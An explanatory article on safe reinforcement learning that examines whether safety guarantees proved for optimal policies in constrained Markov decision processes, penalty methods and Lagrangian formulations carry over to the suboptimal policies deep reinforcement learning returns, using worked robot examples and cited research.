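# Do safety guarantees for optimal policies hold for the policies that deep reinforcement learning finds?

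## What do the guarantees promise, and what does deep reinforcement learning return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number that scores the result, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the behaviour to avoid some harm or stay within some limit. Researchers in this field have proved many theorems about optimal behaviour, the best that any agent could do on the stated problem. Deep reinforcement learning, which encodes the behaviour in a neural network, usually returns suboptimal behaviour. The theorems do not directly apply to that behaviour, so further argument or measurement is needed to find out how much of the proven safety it retains.

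### States, costs and a robot with two routes

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

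J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

Safety is expressed as a cost, a number separate from the reward that records harm or the use of a limited resource at each step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard constrained Markov decision process, in which the aim is to maximise J(π) while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs at or below a limit d. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

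In a simple example, a robot carries a part from a dock to a workbench and earns a reward of 100 on delivery. The short route crosses a narrow ledge in one step. With probability 0.02 the robot falls, which ends the task with no reward and does 10 units of damage. The long route takes five steps along a rough corridor, where the robot never falls but each step does 0.1 units of damage. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.98 × 100 = 98 for the ledge and 0.9⁴ × 100 ≈ 65.6 for the corridor, where delivery comes four steps later. Without a constraint, the optimal policy takes the ledge.

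### Four kinds of constraint

"Safe" can mean several things for this robot. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations, and four of them cover most of these meanings. A limit on expected total cost restricts the total damage per run, averaged over many runs. A limit on the probability of failure restricts the share of runs in which the robot ever falls. A limit on total cost that holds with probability one requires the total damage to stay under the limit in every run that can occur. A rule that holds in every state restricts each step, also with probability one. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits on a robot arm as an example of such a rule, since exceeding them even once can ruin the hardware.

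The table sets a limit of each kind for the robot. Costs are undiscounted here, to keep the arithmetic plain.

| Constraint | Limit | Ledge | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total damage | 0.6 | 0.2, kept | 0.5, kept |
| Probability of a fall | 1% | 2%, broken | 0%, kept |
| Total damage in every possible run | 0.6 | up to 10, broken | 0.5, kept |
| Damage at every single step | 0.05 | up to 10, broken | 0.1, broken |

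The ledge meets the limit on average damage because falls are rare, but it violates the other three constraints. The corridor violates only the rule for single steps, although its total damage is small. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the limit on falls were 5%, the ledge would satisfy it but still exceed the budget. If the corridor were seven steps long, its damage of 0.7 would exceed both the expected limit and the budget, while the chance of a fall would stay at zero.

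The four are logically linked, but the links depend on how the designer defines the cost. Suppose each visit to an unsafe state costs 1, with no discounting. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the expected cost then also caps the probability of failure at the same number, because the chance of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits. The robot's cost is damage, and a fall counts as 10, so a limit of 0.6 on expected damage guarantees only that falls happen in at most 6% of runs.

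Discounting weakens the link further. If the cost is 1 at the moment of failure, its expected discounted sum is the discounted risk ρ, which is the expected value of γ raised to the time of failure, counting zero when failure never happens. With γ = 0.9, a 2% chance of falling at time 20 adds only 0.02 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.0024 to ρ. A policy with that risk would meet a discounted limit of 1% even though its chance of falling is 2%.

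In a constrained problem, an optimal policy may have to randomise. If the 1% limit on falls is the only constraint, a robot that always picks the same route must use the corridor, which gives a value of 65.6. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the corridor and the ledge crosses the ledge in half its runs and falls in exactly 1% of them. Its value is about 81.8, the highest any feasible policy can reach.

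### Three claims about safety

Writers on safe reinforcement learning often conflate three claims: that some optimal policy is safe, that every optimal policy is safe, and that the policy the algorithm returns is safe.

When the safety constraint is part of the problem, every optimal policy satisfies it, because policies that violate it are excluded. Training algorithms usually subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward instead, and search for a policy that maximises the combined score. The penalty is either a fixed amount for failure or has an adjustable weight (a Lagrange multiplier). Because this is a different problem, a proof is needed to show that its optimal policies are safe.

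Suppose the designer requires that the robot never fall and subtracts a penalty p from the reward if it does. The ledge is then worth 98 − 0.02p, while the corridor is still worth about 65.6. At p ≈ 1,620 the two routes tie. One optimal policy, always taking the corridor, is safe at that penalty, but taking the ledge is also optimal, and so is any mixture of the two. An algorithm that solved the problem perfectly could return any of these policies. Above that penalty, every optimal policy takes the corridor. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee of this stronger kind in *Safe Value Functions*. They show that in deterministic systems, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe from every state in which failure is still avoidable. They leave approximation errors aside.

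Because of those errors, the returned policy can be unsafe even when every optimal policy is safe. With p = 2,000, the ledge is worth 58, and a policy that takes it one time in ten has a value of about 64.8, roughly 1% below the best. By most standards training has gone well, but the robot still falls in 2 out of every 1,000 runs, and the requirement allowed no falls.

Even without neural networks, a guarantee can cover a different policy from the one that is deployed. Primal-dual methods, which are popular for constrained problems, alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty on cost. Their proofs typically cover a mixture policy, which picks at random from all the policies produced during training. Suppose training swings between "always ledge" and "always corridor", spending half its time on each. The mixture falls in 1% of runs and meets the 1% limit, but the final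 policy may well be "always ledge", which falls in 2% of runs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, observe that practitioners give up the guarantee by deploying the final policy, because storing every intermediate policy takes too much memory. When they wrote in May 2026, they knew of no method that both had a proof for its final policy and ran efficiently on large problems.

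That paper proves that its method's final policy is within ε of the best value and violates the constraint by at most ε, after a number of gradient evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁶. By October, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from the same group (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had reduced this growth to roughly 1/ε³·⁵ with a different method, so halving the error takes about eleven times the work instead of sixty-four. Both proofs cover policies stored as a table or as a simple log-linear function of hand-chosen features, but neither covers deep networks.

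### How deep reinforcement learning finds a policy

In a small problem with known probabilities, a computer can find an optimal policy exactly. It calculates the value of every action under the current policy, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Deep reinforcement learning approximates this process from experience. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the actor-critic form, using a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah.

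One neural network is the policy, or actor. It takes the state as input and outputs probabilities for the actions. For Half-Cheetah, it outputs a mean and a spread for the force on each joint. At first the actions are close to random. The program stores each piece of experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer, which holds the latest 100,000 in this example.

Another network, the critic q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. At each update, the program draws a random batch of 256 stored experiences and compares q(s, a) with r + γq(s′, a′), the reward that did follow plus the critic's estimate for the next state. It then takes a small gradient step on the critic's weights to reduce the difference. A similar step on the policy's weights makes actions with above-average estimates more probable and the rest less so. With soft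 actor-critic, an algorithm of this type, Half-Cheetah learns to run after about 200,000 steps of experience. Safe versions commonly add a critic for future cost and use its estimates to make costly actions less probable.

The critic learns partly from its own estimates, and the buffer contains states that the current policy might rarely visit. Vernade and colleagues write that, as a result, the gradients are biased, the critic's updates can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and training can settle on a suboptimal policy. Some evidence suggests that large networks reduce the mismatch between the buffer and the current policy. Still, soft actor-critic and the closely related TD3, both standard tools, have no convergence guarantee.

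### Three sources of error

A trained policy can miss the optimum because of what the network can represent, what optimisation finds, or what finite data reveal.

Representation comes first because training cannot fix its limits. A network of a given size can express only some policies and value functions. If it cannot distinguish a wet ledge from a dry one, it must treat both alike. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh experience and restricts how far each update moves the policy.

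The main theorem in that analysis assumes that the critic can match the true values exactly on the states the policy visits. An extension drops this assumption, which adds a permanent error term to the bounds for both the critic and the policy.

Optimisation can fail to find a good network even when one exists. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) notes that finding the best neural approximation is a non-convex and possibly intractable problem. Gradient steps are not guaranteed to solve it. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) tried to measure the shortfall by comparing the learned policy with the best experience the agent had generated during training. The best experience scored two to three times higher. Where actions or outcomes are random, some of that gap may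 be luck, because the comparison is between a best run and an average one. But the gap suggests that agents often find good behaviour and fail to retain it.

A learner can also go wrong because its data are finite. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) illustrates this with a learner that estimates each action's reward by a sample average and picks the highest. This favours actions whose sampled rewards happened to be above their true average. The problem is worse when harms are rare. If each crossing of the ledge carries a 2% risk of a fall, there is a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance that 50 crossings in the robot's data include no falls, and a learner that relies on the sample alone will then estimate the risk as zero. More data help only if they cover the relevant states and actions. Even for problems small enough to store in tables, the classical convergence proofs require the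 agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

These errors can build up over training. *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) traces critic error to function approximation, finite data and numerical approximation, and bounds the value that the final policy loses. In that bound, an error of size e in every round contributes up to e/(1 − γ)², ignoring constants, which is 10,000e when γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, and real training may do far better.

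Constraint violation splits up in much the same way as lost reward. For problems small enough to store in tables, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) separates it into the error in estimating a policy's cost, the error left by the optimiser, and the difference between the limit the algorithm uses internally and the real one. A designer can therefore offset some error by training against a stricter limit than the real one, provided the size of the error is known. For deep networks it generally isn't. The error terms in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging*

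 depend on the unknown optimal policy, so that paper estimates a stand-in from the best actions a search could find.

Researchers can directly check whether a learned policy is optimal only where they can compute the optimum. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) does this for 155 deterministic problems drawn from common benchmarks. Within 5 million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them. This shows that deep reinforcement learning can find exactly optimal policies but does not always do so. The count does not separate poor optimisation from poor exploration, and the algorithms are several years old.

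### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A robot that learns about the ledge by trial and error will cross it 50 times, on average, before its first fall. Falls harm nobody in a simulator, where what matters is how the finished policy behaves, but in a real warehouse they are the accidents that the constraint was meant to prevent. Safety during training does not imply safety afterward, or the reverse. A policy can become safe after thousands of simulated falls, and an operator who blocks the ledge throughout training may end up with a policy that has never learned to avoid it.

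Theorems about optimal policies apply to the finished policy and don't limit what the agent does during training. Vernade and colleagues point out that an agent can violate constraints while learning even when its objective includes them. In their survey of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues mark whether each has a proof of safety during training, after convergence, or both. They list no proof of safety in either period, or of near-optimality, for constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, two well-known deep methods. They list proofs of near-optimality and of safety after convergence for NPG-PD, a primal-dual method. However, the safety proof covers the mixture policy, and in experiments by Lu and colleagues on a two-action problem, the successive policies of NPG-PD keep oscillating instead of settling on one that meets the constraint.

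## Why does a large enough penalty make every optimal policy safe?

In a deterministic environment, an agent that starts where failure is avoidable can fail only if at some step it has a safe action and takes an unsafe one instead. If the penalty for failure is high enough, the unsafe action always scores worse than the safe one, so no optimal policy takes it. Massiani and colleagues prove this in *Safe Value Functions* and give a formula for a sufficient penalty.

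### States from which failure is unavoidable

The designer begins by naming a failure set, the states that the agent must never enter. To avoid them, the agent has to look more than one step ahead, because some states outside the set lead to failure whatever it does next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car heading for a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone yet, but it is too close and too fast to stop in time even if it brakes at once, while a second car further back can still stop.

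The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The second car is inside the kernel, and the first is outside it, in a "doomed" state. No action leads from a doomed state back into the kernel, because a state with such an action would be in the kernel already. The agent may still delay failure. The longest time to failure, T_f, is the largest number of steps that any policy can take to fail from any doomed state.

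Failure ends the task and incurs a penalty p, so the agent maximises J(π) − pρ(π), where ρ(π) is the policy's discounted risk of failure. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, a policy that fails at step t has ρ(π) = γᵗ.

### The proof

The proof starts by bounding the value of a doomed state. Let R_d be the highest reward available in any doomed state, counting the failure states themselves. An agent in a doomed state collects at most R_d per step, for at most T_f + 1 steps, and then pays the penalty, which delay can shrink by a factor of γ^(T_f) at most. Its value is therefore no higher than

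R_d × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T_f)) − p × γ^(T_f).

(This assumes R_d is not negative. If R_d is negative, replacing it with zero keeps the bound valid.) The first term does not depend on p and the second falls without limit as p grows, so the designer can make the value of every doomed state as low as they like by choosing a large enough penalty.

Now take any policy that starts inside the kernel and eventually fails. There is a last step, T, at which it is still inside, and at that step it takes the fatal action. Compare it with a policy that behaves identically before step T, then takes an action that stays in the kernel, and from there follows the best safe policy. The two collect the same rewards up to step T. After that, the safe one is certain to do better if

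R_out + γ × (highest value of any doomed state) < R_in + γ × V_min.

Here R_out is the highest reward for any action that leads to a doomed state, R_in is the lowest reward for any action that leads to a state in the kernel, and V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel. Massiani and colleagues call this the zeroth-order condition. It compares the best case for leaving with the worst case for staying, so it is stricter than necessary in most states.

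Delaying the fatal action doesn't help an agent escape the penalty. If the agent leaves the kernel at step 1,000, discounting makes the penalty tiny, but it also shrinks any gain from leaving by the same factor, γ¹⁰⁰⁰, so the factor cancels when the two are compared.

When the condition holds, some safe policy scores strictly higher than every policy that fails, so no failing policy can be optimal. The optimal policy is also the best safe policy in the original problem, because safe policies never incur the penalty and so keep their original scores. Raising p further lowers only the scores of failing policies, so the optimal policy is the same for every penalty above the threshold.

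### The threshold and what sets it

Putting the bound on doomed states into the condition and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [ R_d × (1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f).

The first term in the brackets is the most reward a doomed agent can collect before it fails. The second is the most extra reward the fatal action itself can give over a safe one. V_min is what the agent gives up by not staying safe, so the threshold is lower when staying safe is more rewarding. Dividing by γ^(T_f) makes up for discounting between the fatal action and the penalty, so slower failures take a larger penalty to deter.

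The ledge in the earlier example doesn't fit the theorem, because falls there are random. Suppose instead that the warehouse robot sorts parcels at the top of a ramp and earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.9. Doing this forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot can also lunge for a large parcel on the ramp, which earns 40 at once. But it can't brake on the ramp, so the lunge puts it in a doomed state, and two steps later it hits the bottom and breaks. It earns nothing while sliding.

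So R_d = 0, R_out = 40, R_in = 1, V_min = 10 and T_f = 2, and the formula gives p* = (39/0.9 − 10)/0.81 ≈ 41.2. Comparing lunging with sorting directly gives the same threshold. The penalty arrives three steps after the robot decides to lunge, so lunging is worth 40 − 0.729p. At p = 41 that is 10.11, slightly more than the 10 from sorting, so every optimal policy lunges at the first opportunity. At p = 42 it is 9.38, so every optimal policy sorts parcels forever.

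Changing the example shows how the rewards move the threshold, and where the formula asks for more than necessary.

| Version of the example | p* from the formula | Lowest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Sliding earns 5 per step | 57.9 | 52.9 |
| Sorting costs 1 per step instead of earning 1 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| The warehouse also has a charging bay, where the robot earns nothing for one step and then returns | 43.8 | 41.2 |

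Rewards on the ramp make failure more attractive. Negative rewards at the top do too, because failure ends them. The charging bay doesn't affect the choice to lunge, but it raises p* by lowering the worst case for staying.

Massiani and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulated satellite, which must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and zero elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. The required penalty rises to 111 when they give a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, because this also rewards some states from which the satellite can no longer avoid failure. It rises to 136 when they instead subtract reward for moving fast and for using the thruster, including in safe states. The required penalty can thus be over a hundred times larger than the rewards, and a designer who guesses it from their size could easily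 set it too low.

A penalty that is too low can also look adequate from some starting points. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it drives, gains reward while it falls, and stops losing reward once it reaches the far end. The formula is tight in this example. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2, and both the fall time and the time scale of discounting set to 1, the threshold is about 4.4. With a penalty of p = 4, a robot that starts within about 0.32 of the edge still drives off. One that starts further away drives to safety, so tests from the middle of the shelf would not reveal the problem.

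The formula is hard to use in practice, because V_min and T_f depend on the viability kernel, which the designer rarely knows. Thomas and colleagues prove a cruder version that needs less information. Their agent stays in the failed state for ever and pays C at every step. They compare the worst possible safe future with the best possible doomed one and find that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

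is enough, where r_max and r_min bound the reward and H is the number of steps within which an unsafe action ends in failure. For the ramp, with r_max = 40, r_min = 0 and H = 3, C must exceed about 14.9 per step. That is equivalent to a single penalty of about 149 at the moment of failure, more than three times what the robot needs. If larger penalties really are harmless, the excess costs nothing.

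### The conditions

The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent starts inside the viability kernel, since outside it failure is unavoidable whatever the penalty. It also requires the tolerated risk to be zero. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample for positive risk limits, in which some solutions of the penalised problem exceed the limit. They suggest only that the theorem is likely to extend to random disturbances when some policy can withstand all of them.

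The time to failure must also have an upper limit. In a finite deterministic environment it always does, because an agent that could put off failure indefinitely would have to revisit a state, and could then repeat that loop forever without failing. Smooth continuous-time models may have no such limit. For example, a walking robot modelled as an inverted pendulum can be doomed to fall and yet take arbitrarily long to do so, if it starts close enough to the edge of the kernel. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are unrealistic at that edge, citing calculations in which a walker that can avoid falling can come to a stop within two steps. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption for walking robots, but each new system needs a separate justification.

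The proof covers deterministic policies, whereas the actor in deep reinforcement learning usually outputs probabilities. Massiani and colleagues remark that their results readily extend to stochastic controllers. With zero tolerated risk, the problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one inside the kernel, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Randomised optimal policies are also safe when the penalty exceeds p*, because every action that leaves the kernel is then strictly worse than the best safe action, and taking one with any positive probability lowers the policy's value. The extension still assumes a deterministic environment.

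The guarantee also requires the agent to maximise only reward minus penalties. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The best policy for that objective gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty makes this policy exactly safe. A large enough penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level above zero.

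For the ramp robot with a temperature of 1, a penalty of 50 is well above the threshold of 41.2, yet the optimal policy still lunges with a probability of about 0.16% at each step, so the robot breaks after about 640 steps on average. A penalty of 60 cuts the probability to about one in a million. Higher temperatures require higher penalties. A simple remedy, which many practitioners already use, is to deploy the policy's most probable action in each state instead of sampling. Massiani and colleagues show that this version is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite value, provided again that training has found the exact optimum.

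### Why not use an enormous penalty?

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* does not account for approximation error. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration when the policy has to be found numerically, or to an ill-conditioned problem, in which small errors have large effects. They expect the best penalty in practice to be the smallest one that is large enough to make every optimal policy safe.

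In the ramp robot example, raising the penalty makes the critic's errors less likely to change the choice of action, but a very large penalty also makes those errors bigger. At p = 42, the safe action is worth 10 and lunging, the fatal one, is worth 9.38, so an error of 0.7 is enough to reverse their order. At p = 100, lunging is worth −32.9, and only an error of more than 40 would do so. A penalty some way above the threshold therefore helps protect against critic errors. But at p = 1,000,000, lunging is worth about −729,000. Training to reduce squared error will then mostly fit the doomed states, where a relative error of 0.01% is already larger than the whole value of sorting parcels. Since one set of weights serves all states, errors of that size can also distort the values of safe states nearby.

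Quadratic penalties, which grow with the square of the violation, cause a similar difficulty in classical optimisation. In a two-variable example from the lecture notes *Penalty methods*, the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature of the objective is about 25/4 times the penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of 1,000, the ratio is about 6,250, and a gradient step short enough to avoid overshooting in the steep direction makes almost no progress along the shallow one. Lu and colleagues warn of the same difficulty with the quadratic penalty in their method for constrained problems.

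Poor exploration is a separate problem. An agent that has received a huge penalty near the edge of the kernel may avoid the whole area and never learn that much of it is safe. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, saw signs of this when they trained the Half-Cheetah robot under a speed limit. They used a quadratic penalty whose coefficient grew during training. Raising the coefficient's starting value at first sped up convergence and reduced violations. But at 2.0, ten times the next-highest value they tried, exploration suffered and the final policy was overly cautious. Thomas and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with their per-step penalty, where larger values substantially reduced violations during training but slowed learning of the task.

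Newer results show both the benefits and the drawbacks of a large penalty. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained soft actor-critic with a low and a high penalty on two simulated tasks with deterministic dynamics. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a winding path while staying in its lane, and a quadrotor had to fly a loop while staying under a ceiling. Both reference paths leave the safe region, so the reward pulls the agent towards failure. The researchers trained each version ten times and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes.

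| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Yun and colleagues' own method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty removed nearly all failures, which is consistent with the theorem, and the worst breach of the quadrotor's ceiling was 4 millimetres. But under the theorem an optimal policy is also the best safe policy, and a better safe policy than these clearly existed. The researchers' own method, which corrects unsafe actions using a known model of the dynamics, was safe in every episode and followed the path more closely. It also had smaller errors in speed and orientation on both tasks, so safety did not require such cautious behaviour. The experiment tested only two penalty levels,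 so it does not show whether a moderate penalty would have preserved safety with less loss of performance.

A designer who doesn't know p* can let the algorithm search for a suitable penalty. Augmented Lagrangian methods, such as the one Li and colleagues used, combine an adjustable multiplier with a quadratic penalty so that the penalty doesn't have to become extreme. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes that in deep reinforcement learning this combination can make the multiplier grow rapidly and training oscillate, and often needs careful tuning for each task.

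Better tuning would not repair the proof. It relies on the values of safe states being independent of what happens in doomed ones, and on each state's value being the best available sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. Massiani and colleagues point out that both properties fail when a neural network represents the values. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for the best policy that a given network can represent.

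## When some risk is allowed, can an optimal solution of the penalised problem be unsafe?

An optimal solution of the penalised problem can be unsafe when the designer allows some risk. The penalty that matches the risk limit leaves safe and unsafe policies tied for the best score, so an algorithm that solves the penalised problem perfectly can return an unsafe one. If the designer allows no risk, every penalty above p* makes every optimal policy safe. The penalised and constrained problems can therefore have different solutions when some risk is allowed, even though they have the same best value.

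### The Lagrangian method

Let C(π) be the expected discounted cost of a policy and d the limit on it. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one score,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising this score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost. Write D(λ) for the highest score any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best constrained value, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d and so scores at least J(π). The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. It has one variable per constraint and is convex, since D is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ. The duality gap is the distance that remains between the lowest D(λ) and the best constrained value.

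In the example of the robot with two routes and a 1% limit on falls, the ledge is worth 98 with a 2% risk of falling and the corridor is worth 65.6 with no risk, so D(λ) is the larger of 98 − 0.01λ and 65.6 + 0.01λ. The two lines cross at λ ≈ 1,620, where both equal 81.8. The best feasible policy, which tosses a fair coin to choose the route, is also worth 81.8, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not randomise, its best feasible value would be 65.6 and the gap would be about 16.2.

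### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). This isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it turns right at two forks in a row, and any left turn ends the task. Ignoring discounting, always turning right is worth 1 and always turning left is worth 0, but tossing a coin at each fork is worth 1/4, not the average of the two values, 1/2.

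The proof gets round this by describing each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + …].

The value of a policy is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and its cost has the same form. Both are linear in μ. In a finite problem, a non-negative μ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one linear balance equation per state, which equates the time spent there with the time flowing in. The average of two occupancy measures is therefore also an occupancy measure. Dividing μ(s, a) by its total over the actions in state s gives a policy with that occupancy measure. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through this step and shows that a policy that looks only at the current state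 can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy.

In the average of the two occupancy measures, half the visits to the first fork and all visits to the second end in a right turn, because the agent that always turns left never reaches the second fork. The recovered policy therefore turns left or right with equal probability at the first fork and always turns right at the second. Its value is 1/2, the average of the two policies' values.

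Now let P(d) be the best value under limit d. Averaging the best policies for two limits in this way gives a policy with the average reward and the average cost, so P at the average limit is at least the average of the two values. P is therefore concave, and a straight line of some slope λ* touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. (Slater's condition ensures that the line isn't vertical.) Any policy π is feasible when the limit equals its own cost, so

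J(π) ≤ P(C(π)) ≤ P(d) + λ*(C(π) − d).

Rearranging this gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P(d). With the multiplier set to λ*, no policy can score more than the best constrained value, so the duality gap is zero.

The argument needs randomised policies, because the occupancy measures of deterministic ones do not form a convex set. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) restores the result for deterministic policies under a non-atomicity assumption. Roughly, this means that no single state may have positive probability, so that small differences between states can replace random choices of action. The argument also needs a single set of transition probabilities. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) require the constraint to hold under the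 worst of a range of possible models, and they construct a problem with two states and two actions that has a positive duality gap. A designer who wants a safety margin against modelling errors therefore can't rely on the theorem.

### A zero gap does not make the policy feasible

The theorem equates two values but does not determine which policies reach them. Every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies can too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why such policies usually exist. With λ fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, this deterministic policy does not solve it, but at λ* it has the same Lagrangian value as the policies that do. Mixtures of it with a solution also have that value,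 so there are infinitely many maximisers.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two actions. Staying put gives no reward. The other action leads to a failure state, where the agent earns 1 and, one step later, incurs the penalty p. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. An agent that chooses failure with probability θ has an expected reward of 0.1θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ, so the best feasible choice is θ = 0.1.

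In the penalised problem, the score is 0.1θ − 0.01pθ. Below p = 10 the best policy always fails, and above it the best policy never does. At exactly 10 the score is zero for every θ. Failing 10% of the time is then optimal, but so is failing every time, which carries ten times the permitted risk. The duality gap is nevertheless zero. (These formulas treat the choice as made once. If the agent faced it again after every step of staying put, the best θ would be 1/11, and the tie at 10 would remain.)

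The right penalty does not depend on the limit either. If the designer allowed a risk of 0.05, the best feasible policy would choose failure half the time, but the matching penalty would still be 10, so the penalised problem would be the same for both limits.

A maximiser at λ* solves the constrained problem if it is feasible and, when λ* is positive, reaches the limit exactly. The blog post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to gain by changing. Similarly, the policy to look for is one for which λ* would remain the right multiplier even if the multiplier could adjust to it.

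With a single constraint, a designer who cares more about safety than reward can simply set the multiplier a little too high. Suppose π maximises the Lagrangian at λ and π′ does so at a higher λ′. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own multiplier, and adding the two inequalities gives

(λ′ − λ)(C(π) − C(π′)) ≥ 0,

so the higher multiplier never leads to a higher cost. At λ* at least one maximiser meets the limit, so above λ* all of them do. The price is lost reward. With p = 11 the agent in the two-action problem never fails but earns nothing, and above 1,620 the warehouse robot always takes the corridor, for 65.6 instead of 81.8. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. For a single constraint and exact optimisation, that is a problem of reward more than of safety.

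### Two requirements that no weighting can meet

With two constraints, setting the multipliers high may not work. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The example uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums.

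The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every state, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each state. To find it with a Lagrangian, the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The table covers every possible choice of λ₁ and λ₂.

| Weights | What the optimal policies do | Why this fails |
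|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ differ | Neglect the region with the lower weight | That region gets none of the time |
| Equal, below 1 | Return to base every other step | The regions share half the time but need two thirds |
| Equal, above 1 | Stay in one region for good | The other region gets none of the time |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since all states pay the same | Most of these policies break a requirement |

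At the optimal multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every policy is optimal for the penalised problem, so finding the correct one among them is as hard as solving the original problem. Raising the weights doesn't help, because more weight on one region draws the agent away from the other.

A better-designed reward would also fail, because any reward that depends only on the current state and action has a deterministic optimal policy. Such a policy always leaves the base in the same direction, so it never monitors one of the regions.

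### Randomising over policies

One remedy is the mixture policy, which randomly picks one of the policies from training. For the monitoring problem, a suitable mixture alternates between the base and R1 with probability 1/3, alternates between the base and R2 with probability 1/3, and stays permanently in R1 or in R2 with probability 1/6 each. On average, the agent spends a third of its time in each state.

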